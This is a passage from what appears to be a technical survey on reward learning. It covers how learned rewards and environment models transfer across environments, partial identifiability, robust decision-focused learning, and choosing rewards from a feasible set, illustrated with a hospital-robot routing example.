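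Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. Whenever an action has different outcome probabilities in two environments, some reward function has the correct average in the first and any chosen average in the second. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state. Rewards that depend only on the current state and action can't fail in this way, but they can still contain information about the old environment.

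The optimal advantage, from the section on regret judgments, can give good decisions in one environment and bad ones in another. It equals the true reward shaped with Φ = V*, averaged over the next state, so it leads to the right policy in the environment it was computed for. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, and a junction has a left door to a room one step from the goal and a right door to a room three steps from it. Going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has one of −2. If builders swap the rooms behind the doors, a robot that still uses these advantages as its reward goes left and takes two unnecessary steps. A robot that used the shaping formula instead would use the potential of the room it actually reaches, so it would go right.

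### What demonstrations in one environment leave open

A reward is partially identifiable if several rewards would fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is harmless when all the remaining rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. For finding the best policy in the environment that the data came from, most of the data sources they study are good enough. (Error-free comparisons of runs are an exception, as the earlier example of a gamble showed.)

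Reusing a learned reward in other environments requires more than good decisions in one. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) defines a learned reward as ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each of them, its best policy loses at most ε under the true reward. So ε bounds the largest decision loss across the set. If the set contains every small variation of some environment, exact transfer requires knowing the reward up to an added constant.

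One expert in one environment can't provide this unless the learner restricts the form of the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two experts with the same reward can provide it if their environments differ enough. Each expert's behaviour then rules out some rewards that are consistent with the other's, just as the nurse's choice in the other wing ruled out very high disturbance weights.

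That result assumes the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct a case where nearly exact knowledge isn't enough. The true reward is 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In both training environments, the expert's actions have almost no effect on the next state, so the expert acts almost at random. A reward with the wrong sign explains this behaviour nearly as well as the true one, even though the environments formally meet the condition. In a third environment, where actions control the state, the policy planned from that reward does badly.

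They therefore measure how different two environments are, not only whether they differ. If the demonstrations come from two sufficiently different environments, a reward that fits them well enough is guaranteed to transfer to any other environment. With demonstrations from only one environment, the guarantee covers only small changes in its dynamics.

### The same problem for environment models

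Conversely, an environment model trained to give good decisions may fail when the reward changes. *Robust Decision-Focused Learning for Reward Transfer* (Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) is motivated by medical uses, where the course of a disease stays the same but patients differ in how much they mind side effects. The reward in the paper is a mixture, R_w = wR₁ + (1 − w)R₀, and w can change after training.

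In the simplest test, an agent moves 1.5 units when it steps in one direction and 5 units when it steps in the other, but the model must use the same step length for both. The training reward, with w = 1, depends only on the first direction.

| Model | Step lengths | Return on the training reward | Average return for w from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-focused | 1.5 and 1.5 | 51 | −11.0 |
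| Two-stage | 3.25 and 3.25 | 50 | 224.8 |
| Robust decision-focused | 3.5 and 3.5 | 50 | 225.2 |
| True dynamics | 1.5 and 5 | 51 | 269.9 |

The decision-focused model is perfect for the training reward. But when the second direction starts to matter, its planner underestimates steps in that direction and sends the agent over a cliff.

The robust method uses the fact that many models can have nearly the same decision loss. Among those that do well on the training reward, it looks for the one that also does best on other rewards. In the notation used earlier, with P_θ for the learned model and w̄ for the training weight, it chooses θ to

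maximise the average over w of V(d(P_θ, R_w); P_true, R_w),

subject to V(d(P_θ, R_w̄); P_true, R_w̄) ≥ δ.

During training, the method uses the learned model to plan a policy for each of several evenly spaced values of w. It scores each policy under the true dynamics and differentiates through the planner as before. The user supplies the range of w and the lowest acceptable return δ.

In the step-length test, the robust model barely beat two-stage learning. Its advantage was clearer in a chemotherapy simulator with a linear model of the disease. With w = 0.75 in training, the decision-focused model scored 12.4 on the training reward and 8.0 on average for w between 0.5 and 1. The robust model scored lower on the training reward, at 11.0, but higher on average, at 10.1. Two-stage learning scored about −12 on both.

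The paper's 2024 revision explains part of this. The robust model overestimates future drug levels when the current level is already high, so its planner withholds doses when side effects matter. For simulated patients who could tolerate only four to six doses, its plans shrank tumours by about 35%, compared with 20% for the decision-focused model. Sharma and colleagues also used records of 5,939 intensive-care stays. They trained on a reward for blood pressure and kidney function, then shifted the reward's weight to oxygen levels and consciousness. The decision-focused model's score dropped sharply, and the robust model did best. These scores are importance-sampling estimates, so they are less certain than the simulator results.

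The theory mainly confirms that ordinary decision-focused training gives no useful guarantee for a reward that wasn't used in training. The bound on the loss for such a reward is γr_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 90r_max, which is nine times the most that any policy can lose (10r_max).

### When both parts are learned

A learned reward leads to good decisions only under particular dynamics, and a learned environment model does so only for particular rewards. Two models that are each adequate in this sense can still produce a bad decision when combined.

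Suppose an environment model predicts that route C takes 6.5 minutes instead of 7. With the true weights, C's estimated cost is then 10.5, and the robot correctly takes A. With the correct travel times and the learned weights (1, 3.1), C's estimated cost is 10.1, and the robot again takes A. But with both the predicted time and the learned weights, C's estimated cost is 9.6, so the robot takes C and has a regret of 1, even though each model had zero regret when tested with the true version of the other.

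The reward counterpart of the robust objective is to choose R̂ to maximise the average of V(d(P, R̂); P, R_true) over a range of environments P. Sharma and colleagues can compute their version because they know each reward in the range and have either a simulator or a log. The hospital's operators could list the buildings they care about, but they couldn't score the robot's routes there without R_true. At best, they can consider every reward consistent with their data.

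### The best reward depends on its use

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask which reward to use when feedback leaves a set of possible rewards, called the feasible set. They define an error d(r̂; r), the harm done in a given application by using r̂ when the true reward is r, and choose the r̂ that minimizes the largest error over the feasible set.

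This reward need not belong to the feasible set. In their example, a driver who is late does 100 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and someone wants to predict the driver's speed on a day without time pressure. The prediction is 100 km/h if the driver always speeds and 50 km/h if the driver speeds only when late. A reward that predicts 75 km/h is certainly wrong, but its error is at most 25 km/h, whereas either feasible reward could be off by 50 km/h. Similarly, the average weight of 3.2 in the Bayesian example was not one of the candidates, which were 2 and 5.

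Lazzati and Metelli conclude that two applications of the same feedback generally need two rewards. For example, if someone were using the prediction to decide whether it is safe to cross the road, underestimating the speed would be much worse than overestimating it, so 100 would be a better prediction than 75.

Their worked case concerns transfer. An observer has demonstrations and comparisons, possibly from several environments, and wants to know how much better policy π₂ is than policy π₁ in a new environment, according to the true reward. For a candidate reward r, this difference is ΔJ(r) = V(π₂; P, r) − V(π₁; P, r). The method has three steps:

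1. Find the feasible reward r_M with the largest difference, M.
2. Find the feasible reward r_m with the smallest difference, m.
3. Use the midpoint (r_M + r_m)/2.

The feasible set is convex here, so it contains the midpoint. Because ΔJ is linear in the reward, the midpoint gives a difference of (M + m)/2, which is off by at most (M − m)/2. An arbitrary reward from the set could be off by twice as much.

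Lazzati and Metelli simulated a road with three kinds of objects, each with its own reward, and compared always steering left with always steering right. Given six pieces of feedback, the difference between the two policies could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint reward gave 0.2, and the true difference was 0.39. Choosing the midpoint halved the largest possible error, from 1.64 to 0.82. But the range includes zero, so the feedback wasn't enough to determine which policy was better, and the estimate had the correct sign partly by luck.

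When the application is planning, the choice of reward can matter much more. Lazzati and Metelli show that in some problems an arbitrary feasible reward can lose the entire return, even though the best choice loses nothing. The hospital has a mild version of this. A log in which the nurse always takes A is consistent with any disturbance weight of 3 or more. At exactly 3 a planner may pick C, and at any higher weight it picks A.

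All these error limits assume that the feasible set contains the true reward. Assuming that demonstrators are perfect instead of nearly perfect makes the set smaller and the calculated error lower. But it also makes the set more likely to exclude the true reward, and the calculated error doesn't reflect that risk.

### How much of the reward is worth learning?

Researchers disagree about what reward learning should aim for. Some think a learner should find out only what current decisions require. This needs little data, since one error-free answer can determine the route in the first building. In Wilde and colleagues' driving experiments, the cost of the learned path predicted performance in new situations far better than the accuracy of the weights did. That result supports this view for small changes, but their mobile-robot task, where the start and goal moved, does not support it.

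The other view is that the learner should recover as much of the reward as possible, because the point of learning a reward is to reuse it. Accurate weights limit the regret in every building, which good decisions in one building can't guarantee. If the disturbance weight is off by at most 0.1, Liu's bound limits the regret in any building to 0.1 times the difference in disturbances between the chosen route and the best one. Learning the weight this accurately takes more questions. If the weight is known to be between 3 and 5 and each error-free answer halves that range, it takes five questions to make the range narrower than 0.1.

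Learning a transferable reward from demonstrations requires access to several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where an expert demonstrates. After trying each environment in turn, their method picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect decisions in at least one environment in the set. They prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the other comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it.

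The test used small random MDPs, with ten training environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. In the first column, the training environments all differed from each other by a similar amount, and in the second, some were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments, no initial round | 2.86 | 12.63 |
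| Chosen environments after an initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A learned reward does not necessarily transfer to a new environment, as the last two rows show. With data from one environment, replanning with the learned reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. When all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward, IRL had no clear advantage over imitation.

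Choosing environments helped most when some differed from each other more than others did. In a set of 100 mazes, choosing which maze to use next needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. The method often chose mazes that nobody could solve, because an expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another. That inference holds only if the expert behaves as modelled. The experts were simulated, with a known degree of randomness, and a person in an unsolvable maze might stop instead of wandering. The best results came from the version without an initial round, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

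Reward transfer remains difficult in larger problems. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, describe it as unreliable for new combinations of dynamics and goals. Their method learns separate representations of dynamics and goals and improves transfer in simulated control tasks, but it still uses a small amount of data from the new combination.

Operators who know where they will use a reward can learn it just precisely enough to get good decisions in those places. At all three hospital sites, any disturbance weight between 3.5 and 5 gives the right route, so the operators only need to ask the nurse whether avoiding a disturbance is worth more than 3.5 minutes and whether it is worth more than 5. If a fourth building is added later, they will need the full range of weights consistent with the nurse's answers, which they can't recover from a single stored weight such as 4. They can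 then check whether every weight in that range gives the same route in the new building, and ask the nurse another question if it doesn't.
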